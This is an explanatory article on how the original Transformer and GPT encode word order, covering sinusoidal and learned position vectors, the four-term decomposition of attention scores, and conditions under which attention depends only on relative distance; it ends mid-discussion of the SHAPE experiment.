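# Position encodings in the original Transformer and GPT: relative distance and the direction of a sequence

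## What attention computes and why it needs position vectors

A Transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) and uses those vectors to translate, classify or continue a text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and the GPT language models descend from it. Many earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word after another, so word order affected their computation. The Transformer processes all the words of its input in parallel and relates them through attention, an operation that compares them in pairs without regard to their positions. It therefore needs another way to represent word order. The original Transformer and GPT add to each word's vector a position vector that marks the word's place in the sequence.

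People often say that the original Transformer's position vectors encode how far apart two words are but not which comes first. Whether this is right depends on how the rest of the network uses the vectors, so this section starts with the parts of attention.

### The parts of attention

A token is the unit of text the model processes, usually a word or part of a word. The model has one trainable vector, called a word vector, for each token in its vocabulary. Word vectors have 512 entries in the base version of the original Transformer and 768 in GPT.

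Attention compares vectors by their dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they stand at right angles and negative when they point in opposing directions. Attention does not apply it to the word vectors directly. It first multiplies the vector at each position by three trained matrices, which yield a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position t with the key at position s is a score, and the score determines how much of the value at s goes into the output at t. If x_t and x_s are the input vectors at the two positions, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the score is

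(W_Qᵀ x_t) · (W_Kᵀ x_s) = x_tᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_s = x_tᵀ M x_s

where the superscript ᵀ swaps rows and columns. The two matrices enter the score only through their product M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, the query-key matrix, so M alone settles how any two input vectors score.

The model then divides every score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query (64 in the original Transformer). Vaswani and colleagues explain that the dot product of a query and a key has variance d_k if their entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and that very large scores would leave almost no gradient for training. The division doesn't affect word order, so the formulas below omit it.

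The softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output at position t is the weighted average of all the values, using these weights.

A head is one such computation, with its own three matrices. The original Transformer runs eight heads side by side in each layer, and GPT runs twelve. The layer joins the outputs of its heads and passes the result through a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately using the same weights. After both the attention step and the feed-forward step, the layer adds the step's input to its output (a residual connection) and rescales each vector (layer normalisation).

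The original Transformer has two stacks of six layers. In the encoder, which processes the source sentence, every position can attend to every other. The decoder, which produces the translation, has a causal mask that sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. GPT is a single stack of twelve masked layers. It learns to predict the next token, and without the mask each position could attend to the token it has to predict. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a bidirectional encoder, meaning a Transformer with no causal mask.

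### Why order disappears

Suppose the words in "dog bites man" have two-dimensional vectors: (1, 0) for "dog", (1, 1) for "bites" and (0, 1) for "man". Let M be the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product, and let each value equal the word vector. The query at "dog" scores 1 with "dog", 1 with "bites" and 0 with "man". Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the output is (0.84, 0.58). The same steps give "bites" the output (0.79, 0.79).

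For the input "man bites dog", attention compares the same three vectors in the same pairs and produces the same scores. "Dog" again receives (0.84, 0.58), though it is now third instead of first, and "bites" again receives (0.79, 0.79), so the outputs don't show who bit whom.

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, gives a short proof that the result holds for any choice of numbers. The proof stacks the n input vectors as the rows of a matrix X. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders those rows when it multiplies X. Its transpose undoes the reordering, so PᵀP is the identity.

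1. The scores for the original order form the table S = X M Xᵀ. For the new order they are (PX) M (PX)ᵀ = P S Pᵀ, the same table with its rows and columns rearranged.
2. Softmax works row by row. Each row holds the same numbers as before in a different sequence, so it has the same sum, and the table of weights A becomes P A Pᵀ.
3. The values V become PV.
4. The output is (P A Pᵀ)(PV) = P A V, because PᵀP drops out. This is the old output AV with its rows in the new order.

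The other parts of a layer process each position separately with the same weights, so they preserve this property, called permutation equivariance, and so does any stack of such layers. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) uses this to extend the argument to the whole model. Much of the literature, including that survey, calls the Transformer "invariant" to order, which is slightly too strong because the outputs change places along with the inputs. The result is fully invariant only if a later step pools the outputs, for instance by averaging them to classify a sentence. Without position vectors, such a classifier would have to give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same label.

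Repeated words cause a worse problem, because the copies become indistinguishable. In "the dog bites the man", swapping the two copies of "the" leaves the input unchanged, so by the proof their outputs must be equal. The two copies therefore have identical vectors at every layer, and no layer can associate one with the dog and the other with the man.

*Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) makes precise a sense in which a Transformer without position vectors lacks only information about order. It proves that such Transformers can approximate, as closely as one likes, any continuous permutation-equivariant function that is zero outside a bounded region. With trainable position vectors added to the input, Transformers can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a closed and bounded region, equivariant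 or not. The theorems establish which functions some Transformer can represent, but leave open what a network of ordinary size learns from text. The number of attention layers in the construction grows very steeply with the precision demanded.

The permutation proof assumes there is no causal mask, so it does not apply to GPT, which uses one. The mask blocks the first position from attending to the second whichever tokens are there. Reordering the tokens therefore does not reorder the mask, and the first step of the proof fails. Li (2026) notes in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the mask makes the direction of the sequence visible but does not provide a fine measure of distance.

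### Which models used which vectors

The remedy in all the early models was addition. If w_t is the word vector of the token at position t and p_t is the position vector for that place, the first layer receives

x_t = w_t + p_t

and the same word now produces a different input in each place.

Vaswani and colleagues used a sinusoidal encoding, in which the entries of p_t are fixed sines and cosines of the position at many frequencies. They also tried a learned position table, which stores one trainable vector for each position up to a maximum length. On their English-to-German development set, the learned table scored 25.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and the sinusoids scored 25.8. Perplexity, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, was 4.92 for both.

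"Attention Is All You Need" kept the sinusoids because they might let the model handle sequences longer than any in training. The paper had also hypothesised that sinusoids would make it easy for the model to learn attention by relative position. A model with learned position vectors had nearly the same translation score, so the comparison gives no sign that this property helped translation. The score is weak evidence about the hypothesis, though, because it does not show how either model used its position vectors.

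GPT learns its position vectors during training. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the model in the 2018 OpenAI paper *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, which lists learned position embeddings "instead of the sinusoidal version proposed in the original work". People often assume that GPT uses sinusoids, an easy mistake because the same paragraph describes the model as largely following the original Transformer. GPT trained on stretches of 512 tokens, so its table of position vectors has 512 rows of 768 numbers, or 393,216 trainable numbers in all.

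*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2 as a model that largely follows GPT, with the context doubled to 1,024 tokens, but does not name its position encoding. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 code on DagsHub contains a trainable table, "wpe", with one row per position, which starts out as small random numbers. Any pattern in the finished table therefore comes from training, unlike the pattern in the sinusoids, which was designed.

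According to Li, BERT and GPT-3 also used learned tables. OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4 uses. Most open models since 2022 use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to position instead of adding vectors to the input. However, *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) describes a recent shift among hybrid models towards dropping explicit position encoding from some layers.

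### The score in four parts

Adding the two vectors has a consequence for the score. Put w_t + p_t and w_s + p_s into the formula, multiply out, and four terms appear:

(w_t + p_t)ᵀ M (w_s + p_s) = w_tᵀ M w_s + w_tᵀ M p_s + p_tᵀ M w_s + p_tᵀ M p_s

Suppose the query is "bites" in second place and the key is "dog" in first place. The word-word term is the score between "bites" and "dog", and it is the same wherever they appear. The word-position term depends only on "bites" and first place, and the position-word term depends only on second place and "dog". The position-position term depends only on the two places, so it is the same for any sentence.

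Because softmax uses exponentials, adding to a score multiplies the weight. Suppose that in the small example above p_tᵀ M p_s equals 2 when t is the second place and s is the first, that every other term containing a position is zero, and that the values are unchanged. In "dog bites man", the weight of "dog" in the output at "bites" rises from 0.21 to 0.67, and the output becomes (0.91, 0.33). In "man bites dog", the extra score goes to "man", and the output is (0.33, 0.91). A single position-position score is therefore enough to give the two sentences different outputs at "bites".

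How much each term affects attention in a trained model has to be measured. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, computed all four terms for a batch of sentences in a trained BERT and found that the two mixed terms looked uniform across positions. A term that is equal for every key cancels in the softmax, so uniform mixed terms would have almost no influence on the attention weights. They reason that a word can appear almost anywhere in a training sample and so has little connection with any particular position. The same reasoning should apply to GPT, which also trained on randomly sampled stretches of text, but Ke and colleagues examined only BERT and judged uniformity by eye.

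They also built a model without the mixed terms, in which words and positions have separate matrices. It averaged 84.47 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 82.96 for a comparable BERT. The gain is limited evidence that removing the mixed terms helps, because more than half of it comes from one test, CoLA, in which models judge whether sentences are grammatical. Attention in the new model also treats the special token at the start of the input differently, which may account for some of the gain.

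The four-term formula is exact only in the first layer, and only in some models. The vectors that reach the second layer already mix words and positions, because position vectors are added into the values and residual connections as well as the scores. In GPT-2 the formula isn't exact even in the first layer, because layer normalisation comes before attention and M is applied to the normalised vector instead of the plain sum w_t + p_t. The position-position term p_tᵀ M p_s is still the natural term to study to see what position vectors can express, because it contains no word vectors.

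### Distance, side and running direction

Position encodings let attention "reason about token distance and direction", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts it. "Direction" can mean two things here, so with distance there are three separate questions.

The offset between a query at position t and a key at position s is t − s, and its size is the distance between the two tokens. Dufter and colleagues illustrate why the offset matters more than the position numbers. Putting "Suddenly" in front of "the cat chased the dog" shifts every word's position but barely changes the meaning, and the offset between "cat" and "dog" stays the same. But distance alone does not distinguish a sentence from its reversal. In both "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", each noun is one step from the verb and two steps from the other noun.

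The sign of the offset tells which of the two tokens comes first, and so on which side the other token lies. Relative to "bites", "dog" has offset +1 in the first sentence, where it comes earlier, and −1 in the second, where it comes later. A model that can use the sign as well as the size of the offset can tell who bites whom. The claim that sinusoidal encodings are "unaware of direction" is about which side the other token is on.

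The position vectors are the same whether a text is fed to a model in its normal order or in reverse. If someone reverses the tokens of an English page, the first token to arrive still receives p_1 and the second p_2, and every token still has an earlier and a later side. If the model can detect the reversal at all, it has to do so from which words occupy which positions, for example from "the" appearing after its noun.

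## How every position gets its own vector

Attention can use how far away another token is, and whether it comes before or after, only if every position has a different vector. The sinusoidal formula guarantees this for sequences of any length. A learned position table doesn't guarantee it, and its rows differ only because of their initial values and the updates they receive in training.

### The sinusoidal formula

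Vaswani and colleagues split the d entries of a position vector into d/2 pairs, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to d/2 − 1. Pair i has the frequency

ω_i = 1 / 10000^(2i/d)

and at position t it holds the two numbers

(sin ω_i t, cos ω_i t).

Each pair is a point on a circle of radius 1. One step along the sequence moves the point by an angle of ω_i radians, so the pair's wavelength, the number of positions it takes to complete a full turn, is 2π/ω_i. The first pair has frequency 1 and a wavelength of 2π, or about 6.3 positions. In the base model, with 512 entries, each wavelength is 3.7% longer than the one before. The 2017 paper gives the longest as 10,000 × 2π, about 62,800 positions. The formula's longest wavelength is actually about 60,600 positions, because i ends at 255 and the exponent stays just below 1.

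A vector of width 8 is small enough to write out. Its four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the first four positions (counting from 0, as programs usually do) have these vectors:

| Position t | sin t | cos t | sin 0.1t | cos 0.1t | sin 0.01t | cos 0.01t | sin 0.001t | cos 0.001t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
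| 1 | 0.841 | 0.540 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.416 | 0.199 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −0.990 | 0.296 | 0.955 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 0.003 | 1.000 |

The sines at positions 1 and 2 are close together, but the cosines separate them. The cosines also make it possible to shift a position vector along the sequence by rotating its pairs. Position affects only the vector's direction, because sin² + cos² = 1 in every pair. All the vectors therefore have the same length, √(d/2), which is 2 here and 16 in the original Transformer.

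### Why no two positions share a vector

The first pair alone is enough to prove that no two positions share a vector. Suppose two whole-number positions t and s have the same first pair, so that sin t = sin s and cos t = cos s.

1. A sine and a cosine together fix a point on the circle, so the angles t and s differ by a whole number of full turns: t − s = 2πk.
2. If t and s are different, k is not zero, and π = (t − s)/(2k), a fraction of two whole numbers.
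3. π is irrational, so no such fraction exists, and t must equal s.

The other pairs never repeat exactly either. Their frequencies are roots of fractions, so if a pair repeated, π would solve a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Lindemann proved in 1882 that π solves no such equation.

*HYPER* (2025) uses sinusoids to mark the order of the items in a relation. It proves that each position's vector is unique by comparing neighbouring frequencies, but the proof has to exclude widths 2, 4 and 8, where the ratio between those frequencies is a whole number. The argument above doesn't compare frequencies, so it also covers the width-8 example.

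*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a theoretical paper on how Transformers can search graphs, takes a route that leads closer to attention. The dot product of two sinusoidal vectors is

p_t · p_s = cos ω_0(t − s) + cos ω_1(t − s) + …

with one term per pair. Each term is 1 when t = s and less than 1 otherwise, so a position vector always has a larger dot product with itself than with any other position vector. Call the smallest shortfall ε. If a head multiplies these dot products by a factor η, then among n positions the matching one receives a weight of at least e^(ηε) / (e^(ηε) + n − 1), which approaches 1 as η grows. Any two positions that differ at all are therefore separable by some attention head. The proof gives no size for ε, however, and a very small ε calls for a very large η.

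### What the slower waves add

With only the first pair, ε becomes tiny even in sequences of modest length. Seven full turns take 43.98 positions, so positions 44 apart land almost on the same point of the circle, at a distance of 0.018, compared with 0.96 for neighbouring positions. To give the right position nine times the weight of the one 44 places away, a head would need an η of about 14,000. At an offset of 710, which is within 0.0001 of 113 full turns, it would need an η of more than a billion.

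The slower pairs remove these near-doubles. In the width-8 encoding, positions 44 apart are 1.68 apart as vectors, mainly because the second pair has turned by 4.4 radians, which leaves it far from where it started. An η of 1.6 now gives the same nine-to-one ratio. Slow pairs alone would not be enough, because the slowest pair in the original Transformer moves by only about 0.0001 from one position to the next.

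*Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, compares the sinusoidal encoding to a clock. The second hand distinguishes moments within a minute but repeats every minute, and the minute and hour hands tell those minutes apart. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) compares the encoding to binary digits, where the last digit changes at every step and each digit to its left changes less often. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) extends the comparison to digits in any base. However, going from 7 to 8 in binary (0111 to 1000) changes all four digits, while a sinusoidal encoding has no such jumps, and the encodings of neighbouring positions are equally far apart throughout the sequence.

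Spreading the position over many entries also protects it from dropout during training. The original Transformer adds the word and position vectors, then sets a random tenth of the sum's entries to zero at each training step. If a single pair of entries encoded the position, dropout would zero at least one of them 19% of the time.

At whole-number positions, the slowest pair never repeats exactly, for the reason given above, so the longest wavelength is not a hard limit on text length. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026), which studies rotary encoding with the same kind of frequencies, argues that this pair does repeat exactly once a text is longer than its wavelength. It does come very close to repeating, so a model must then rely on the faster pairs to distinguish positions a full wavelength apart. This did not affect the 2017 translation model, whose sentences were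 far shorter than 60,000 tokens.

### What a learned table leaves open

A learned position table replaces the formula with a lookup, so position t receives row t of the table. The definition doesn't require any two rows to differ, or neighboring rows such as 7 and 8 to be similar.

In practice the random starting values make the rows differ. *Representational Capacity* (2026), a study of the geometry of language models' vectors, notes that randomly initialised vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Two random vectors with 768 entries typically have a cosine similarity (the dot product divided by both lengths) of around 0.04 in size. The rows of a new table are therefore distinct, but row 7 is about as far from row 8 as from row 700. In the original Transformer, by contrast, neighbouring sinusoidal vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97 before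 training begins.

Training can move the vectors of neighboring positions closer together. In GPT-2, most rows of the trained position matrix follow a smooth curve. But Yedidia, in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, found that the first and last of the 1,024 rows lie away from the others, and had no explanation for the last one. The sinusoidal formula cannot produce such exceptions.

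Training also updates a row only when a text is long enough to reach it. Most sentences in translation are short, so the late rows of a translation model get few updates. Positions beyond the maximum length have no row, so the software needs a rule for handling them. The translation toolkit OpenNMT has a learned encoding that reuses the last row for all of these positions. Their tokens then share one position vector, which the sinusoidal formula prevents.

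Some designs fall between the two. Dufter and colleagues describe an "axial" encoding by Kitaev and colleagues that joins two shorter learned vectors, one for the segment a token is in and one for its place within the segment. It works like a two-digit number. With 32 segments of 32 places, 64 stored vectors give each of 1,024 positions its own combination.

The guarantee of uniqueness made no visible difference in the 2017 paper's test, where the two encodings scored within 0.1 BLEU of each other. By comparison, using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score by 0.9, and using two layers instead of six lowered it by 2.1. Position vectors can still matter, since Dufter and colleagues cite experiments in which Transformers with no position information did much worse on some tasks. The small gap probably means that a learned table does as well as the formula at lengths that training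 covers. The 2017 paper reports no test on longer sentences, where the two should differ most. The sinusoids at least provide a new vector for each position there, although the model has not been trained on those vectors.

### Does adding the vectors blur them?

Distinct position vectors are of little use if adding them to word vectors hides them. Attention receives only the sum, and many pairs of vectors can have the same sum. For example, if "dog" is (1, 0), "man" is (0, 1), and the first two position vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 0), then both tokens in the input "dog man" become (1, 1), and no later step can distinguish them.

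Ke and colleagues raise a more general form of this objection. They argue that a position number doesn't have meaning the way a word does, so it is unreasonable to add the two vectors and then apply the same matrices to both. *Introduction to Transformers* mentions the alternative of appending the position vector to the word vector instead of adding them. The two then occupy separate entries and cannot interfere, but the input is wider.

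Addition can achieve the same separation without the extra width if word vectors and position vectors lie in different directions. If "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "man" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the position vectors use only the last two entries, then the first two entries of the sum hold the word and the last two hold the position. Even when words and positions share entries, a matrix can pick out either part and cancel the other as long as every word vector is orthogonal to every position vector.

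GPT-2 comes close to this. Yedidia applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the position table of the smallest GPT-2. Three directions out of 768 accounted for about 90% of the variance, and the word vectors were concentrated away from those three. About 30 directions captured nearly all of the variance, and they mostly coincided with the directions that the word vectors use least.

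Some of this separation needs no training. Three random directions would contain, on average, only 3/768, or 0.4%, of a word vector's squared length, so even random tables would interfere little. Chance does not explain why the position vectors lie mostly in directions where word vectors have almost no length, which is probably a result of training. The separation isn't perfect, because the word vectors' average is well away from zero in some of the entries that position vectors use most. This overlap is fairly harmless to the extent that it is the same for every word, since a constant shift hides neither the word nor the position.

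Keeping words and positions in separate directions also removes much of Ke and colleagues' objection to shared matrices. The query-key matrix M then divides into four blocks, one for each term in the score, and training can adjust the block for positions without changing the one for words. The remaining objection is limited capacity, because words and positions have to share the 64 entries in each head's query in GPT-2.

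*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) trained probes, which are simple linear readouts, on the vectors inside a language model. In the 16th layer, the dimensions that carried position overlapped little with those for word meaning but considerably with those for sentence structure. Some overlap with sentence structure is to be expected, since grammatically related words often stand close together.

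In the original Transformer, the position vectors are fixed, so only the word vectors can adjust during training to reduce the overlap between the two. Over a sentence of 50 tokens, only 58 of the 256 sine-cosine pairs complete a full turn, and 83 turn by less than a tenth of a radian, about six degrees. In those 83 pairs, the position vector is almost the same for every token, which leaves about a third of the 512 entries nearly free to represent the words.

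## How sinusoidal vectors carry relative distance

Under the sinusoidal formula, the geometric relation between two position vectors depends only on how far apart the positions are, so positions 7 and 12 are related in the same way as positions 107 and 112. A table of random vectors also gives every position its own vector, but the differences between those two pairs have nothing in common, so the table doesn't show a model how far apart two tokens are. Attention can use the sinusoidal relation only if the query-key matrix M preserves it.

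### Moving along the sequence is a rotation

The angle-sum formulas show what a pair (sin ωt, cos ωt) contains k places further on:

1. sin ω(t + k) = cos ωk · sin ωt + sin ωk · cos ωt
2. cos ω(t + k) = −sin ωk · sin ωt + cos ωk · cos ωt

The multipliers cos ωk and sin ωk depend on k but not on t. They form a 2×2 matrix with rows (cos ωk, sin ωk) and (−sin ωk, cos ωk), which rotates the pair by the angle ωk. In the width-8 example, the first pair at position 1 is (0.841, 0.540). For k = 1, the formulas give 0.540 × 0.841 + 0.841 × 0.540 = 0.909 and −0.841 × 0.841 + 0.540 × 0.540 = −0.416, which is the pair at position 2.

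Every pair rotates by its own angle. If R_k is the large matrix with these small rotations along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

p_(t+k) = R_k p_t

for every t. The formula needs both halves of each pair. Li points out that with sines alone no fixed linear map could produce the shift, because the new sine depends on the old cosine.

Vaswani and colleagues based their hypothesis about relative position on this property. A head can use the same matrix at every position in the sequence to attend to the token k places away. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* concludes from the rotation that a Transformer can easily learn to do this.

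The existence of a linear map supports that conclusion less than it seems to. GPT's table has fewer rows than each row has entries, so random rows are almost certainly linearly independent, and some matrix takes each row to the one k places later even before training. But that matrix has to be fitted to each row separately, and fitting it to some rows doesn't determine how it acts on the others. The sinusoidal rotation has one angle per frequency, and it also holds at positions that never occurred in training.

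An experiment in *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits this distinction. They trained six-layer Transformer decoders on 100,000 random sequences, each containing two "trigger" words, to classify the distance between those words. Rotary encoding did best, and the original Transformer's absolute encoding came second. A model with randomly initialised position vectors learned the training examples but failed on new ones. Gu and colleagues attribute this failure to the random vectors' lack of shift invariance. The task is artificial, but it isolates distance better than a translation score does.

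### The dot product of two position vectors

The dot product p_t · p_s is the sum of cosines from the previous section, with one term per pair. Each pair contributes

sin ωt · sin ωs + cos ωt · cos ωs = cos ω(t − s)

by the formula for the cosine of a difference, so the absolute positions drop out and only the offset remains. Geometrically, each term is the cosine of the angle between the pair's two points on the circle. Moving both tokens rotates both points equally and leaves the angle unchanged.

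At width 8 and distance 0, all four cosines are 1, so their sum, the dot product, is 4. At distance 1 they are 0.5403, 0.9950, 0.99995 and almost exactly 1, and the sum is about 3.535. Positions 1 and 2 have this dot product, and so do positions 501 and 502. Changing the sign of the offset doesn't change its cosine, so the sum is the same for a token before and a token after at the same distance.

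| Distance | Width 8 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.000 | 256 |
| 1 | 3.535 | 249 |
| 2 | 2.564 | 232 |
| 3 | 1.965 | 212 |
| 4 | 2.267 | 197 |
| 6 | 3.784 | 188 |
| 10 | 1.696 | 174 |
| 50 | 3.125 | 131 |
| 100 | 1.559 | 112 |

With four frequencies, the sum is a poor measure of distance. It rises from distance 3 to 4, and it is larger at distance 6 than at distance 1 because the fastest pair has nearly completed a turn. At width 512, the many frequencies smooth out most of these swings. The sum drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly, falling by about 19 between distances 50 and 100.

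Even at this width, the decline is not perfectly steady. In *On Position Embeddings in BERT*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2021) found that the sum of cosines keeps falling only up to a distance of roughly 50. At width 512, it first rises between distances 43 and 44, where the fastest pair completes its seventh turn, but by only about 0.01. Beyond that, the sum fluctuates but still falls on average.

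Wang and colleagues conclude that the encoding can strictly distinguish distances only up to 50. This limit applies to the plain dot product, which gives every frequency the same weight. A single pair's contribution falls steadily until the pair has made half a turn, so the score of a head that used only pairs with wavelengths above 1,000 would fall steadily over 500 positions. Such a head would be less precise, because slow pairs barely change from one token to the next. When Wang and colleagues let BERT models learn the frequencies, most were lower than in the 2017 formula. The range of steady decline was also wider in models they tuned to find answers in a passage than in those tuned to classify text.

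### What the query-key matrix does to distance

The position part of an attention score is p_tᵀ M p_s rather than p_t · p_s, and as Li notes, the model has to learn to use the structure in the vectors. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *TENER*, argued that awareness of distance disappears once a model projects the position vectors into queries and keys. They were adapting the Transformer to find names of people, places and organisations in text, and wanted to know why the standard encoder did poorly at it. One of their figures plots p_tᵀ p_(t+k) against k, which gives the familiar peak at zero. It also plots two curves for p_tᵀ W p_(t+k), each with a different random matrix W in place of M, and these have no clear pattern.

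A matrix M can make the score depend on more than relative distance. Suppose M keeps the sine of a pair with frequency 1 and discards the cosine, so the score for positions t and s is sin t · sin s. Positions 0 and 1 then score 0, positions 1 and 2 score 0.765, and positions 2 and 3 score 0.128, even though the positions in each case are one step apart.

Any 2×2 matrix acting on one pair can be written as four parts. Let I be the identity and J the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. If the block of M for this pair has rows (a − c, b + h) and (h − b, a + c), multiplying out gives the score

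a cos ω(t − s) + b sin ω(t − s) + c cos ω(t + s) + h sin ω(t + s).

The a and b terms depend only on the offset between the two tokens. The c and h terms depend on the sum of their positions, t + s, which grows by 2 when both tokens move forward one place, so these terms change along the sequence. The sine-only matrix has a = ½ and c = −½, and its c term makes the scores uneven. A block gives a shift-invariant score exactly when c and h are zero, which leaves aI + bJ. The b term changes sign with the offset, so it can distinguish whether one token comes before or after the other.

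Horn, Shridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Translational Equivariance in Kernelizable Attention*, prove that a block of this form is sufficient for one frequency. They also state the converse, but their written proof covers only the first direction. The rotation property supplies the converse, and extends it to all the frequencies together:

1. Moving both tokens one place replaces p_t by R p_t and p_s by R p_s, where R is the rotation for one step. Shift invariance therefore requires p_tᵀ RᵀMR p_s = p_tᵀ M p_s for all t and s.
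2. Any d consecutive position vectors of width d are linearly independent, because the frequencies all differ. In a sequence at least that long, the equation can hold for every pair of positions only if RᵀMR = M. Since Rᵀ undoes R, this means MR = RM: rotating before M or after it must give the same result.
3. R turns each pair by a different angle. If M carried anything from one pair into another, rotating before M would use the first pair's angle and rotating after it would use the second's, with different results. M therefore cannot mix frequencies.
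4. Within a pair, the only 2×2 matrices that commute with such a rotation are those that themselves rotate and rescale, and these are the matrices aI + bJ.

So for scores to depend only on the offset at every sentence length, M must consist of one block aI + bJ for each frequency, with zeros everywhere else. In a sentence shorter than d tokens, other matrices can also meet this condition, because fewer positions constrain them.

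The size of a head limits how many frequencies it can use. In the original Transformer, a query has 64 entries, so M has rank at most 64. Each nonzero block adds two to the rank, so an exactly shift-invariant head can use at most 32 of the 256 frequencies. No head can reproduce the full cosine sum, but different heads can specialise in different ranges of distance.

### Random matrices and trained ones

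This condition explains the TENER figure. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, but a shift-invariant one has only 512 free numbers, an a and a b for each frequency. If the entries of M are random and independent, on average only 1/512 of the variance of the position score comes from the shift-invariant part. Two random matrices should therefore show no clear pattern, and the same is true of nearly any others. The shape of the curves does not establish whether a matrix is shift-invariant, since even a shift-invariant matrix would give an irregular curve if its a's and b's were random.

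But training doesn't leave M random. The identity matrix keeps the pattern, and so does the matrix given by any other choice of a's and b's. The figure describes a head at the start of training, not what the head can learn. Wang and colleagues also dispute the claim on empirical grounds. They computed the position-position scores in the first layer of four trained BERT models, averaged over heads, and could "slightly see some distance-awareness". This evidence is modest, and it comes from learned position tables rather than sinusoids.

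They also tested a model with fixed sinusoids, trained to translate English into French. They fed it one word repeated many times, so that differences in attention could come only from position, and averaged the first layer's attention over many choices of word. They measured how much the attention weights varied among pairs of positions with the same offset, as a share of the total variation. A perfectly shift-invariant model would score 0. The translation model scored 0.02, compared with 0.99 for a BERT model without position vectors.

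The attention weights in the translation model also fell with distance, at least nearby. In comparisons within 20 positions, the more distant token received more attention only 8% of the time. Over all distances, this rose to 35%, compared with 50% for a random ordering. So this model learned to use distance through its query-key matrices, although an average over heads cannot show which heads did so or how consistently.

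A BERT model with fixed sinusoids was much less regular, at 0.21. Wang and colleagues took a BERT with learned position vectors, replaced those vectors with sinusoids, and trained the model for seven more passes through the data. Its matrices may not have had time to adapt, which would fit the view that the pattern depends on training.

The condition can also be built into a model. Horn and colleagues did this in an image classifier based on the Performer, a Transformer variant with attention that takes less computation, by restricting the position matrix to blocks of the form aI + bJ. When they shifted pictures of trousers sideways, accuracy on them with ordinary position vectors dropped almost to zero after three pixels, while the restricted model still classified about 80% correctly after eight. They had also removed the terms that mix content with position, so the blocks alone do not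 account for the gain. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the restricted model's accuracy was 66.4%, against 69.4% for the ordinary one, which suggests that strict shift invariance can discard information that a task needs.

### Can the words drown out the distance?

Even if the position-position term carried relative distance perfectly, it would be only one of four terms in the attention score. In *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2022) acknowledge the rotation property but object that adding position vectors to word vectors "messes the attention weight", because it is unclear how the four terms relate to position. They classify the sinusoidal Transformer as not shift-invariant.

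The objection is well founded at the start of training. Vaswani and colleagues multiply the word vectors by √512 before adding the position vectors. If the entries of the unscaled word vectors start with a variance of 1/512, a common choice, the scaled vectors have a length of about 22.6, compared with 16 for the position vectors. With a random M, the word-word term then accounts for four ninths of the score's variance, each mixed term for two ninths, and the position-position term for one ninth, of which only a tiny part is shift-invariant.

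*Geometry without Position?* (2026) offers a partial defence by arguing that, under mild assumptions, the mixed terms are typically smaller in expectation than the position-position term. But a term can average nearly zero over many words and still be large for each one. The defence also leaves out the word-word term.

The word-word term interferes with the position signal less than its size suggests, because it does not depend on the words' positions. The position-position term still multiplies a token's attention weight by its own factor, which a strong word match can outweigh but not remove.

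The mixed terms disrupt shift invariance more, because each depends on an absolute position and so changes when a phrase moves. The score is exactly shift-invariant only if these terms also vanish, which is possible with a suitable M if words and positions occupy separate directions.

Trained models with learned position tables come fairly close to this separation. The mixed terms that Ke and colleagues plotted for BERT looked uniform. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) splits the vectors inside GPT-2 and BERT into an average for each position, an average for each text and a remainder. The position and text parts were nearly orthogonal, with cosine similarities of about 0.05. The paper describes the position-position part of the attention score as often dominant, and in one GPT-2 example it was the main reason a head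 attended to neighbouring tokens. Neither study covers sinusoids, and a model with fixed position vectors can achieve the same separation only by adjusting its word vectors and matrices.

Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) report the most direct whole-network test of sinusoids in *SHAPE*. They trained two versions of the base Transformer to translate English into German, on inputs of ten sentences joined together. One version used ordinary sinusoidal positions. In the other, they shifted all the positions in each training sequence by the same random number between 0 and 500, so absolute position became useless and only the distances between positions remained reliable.

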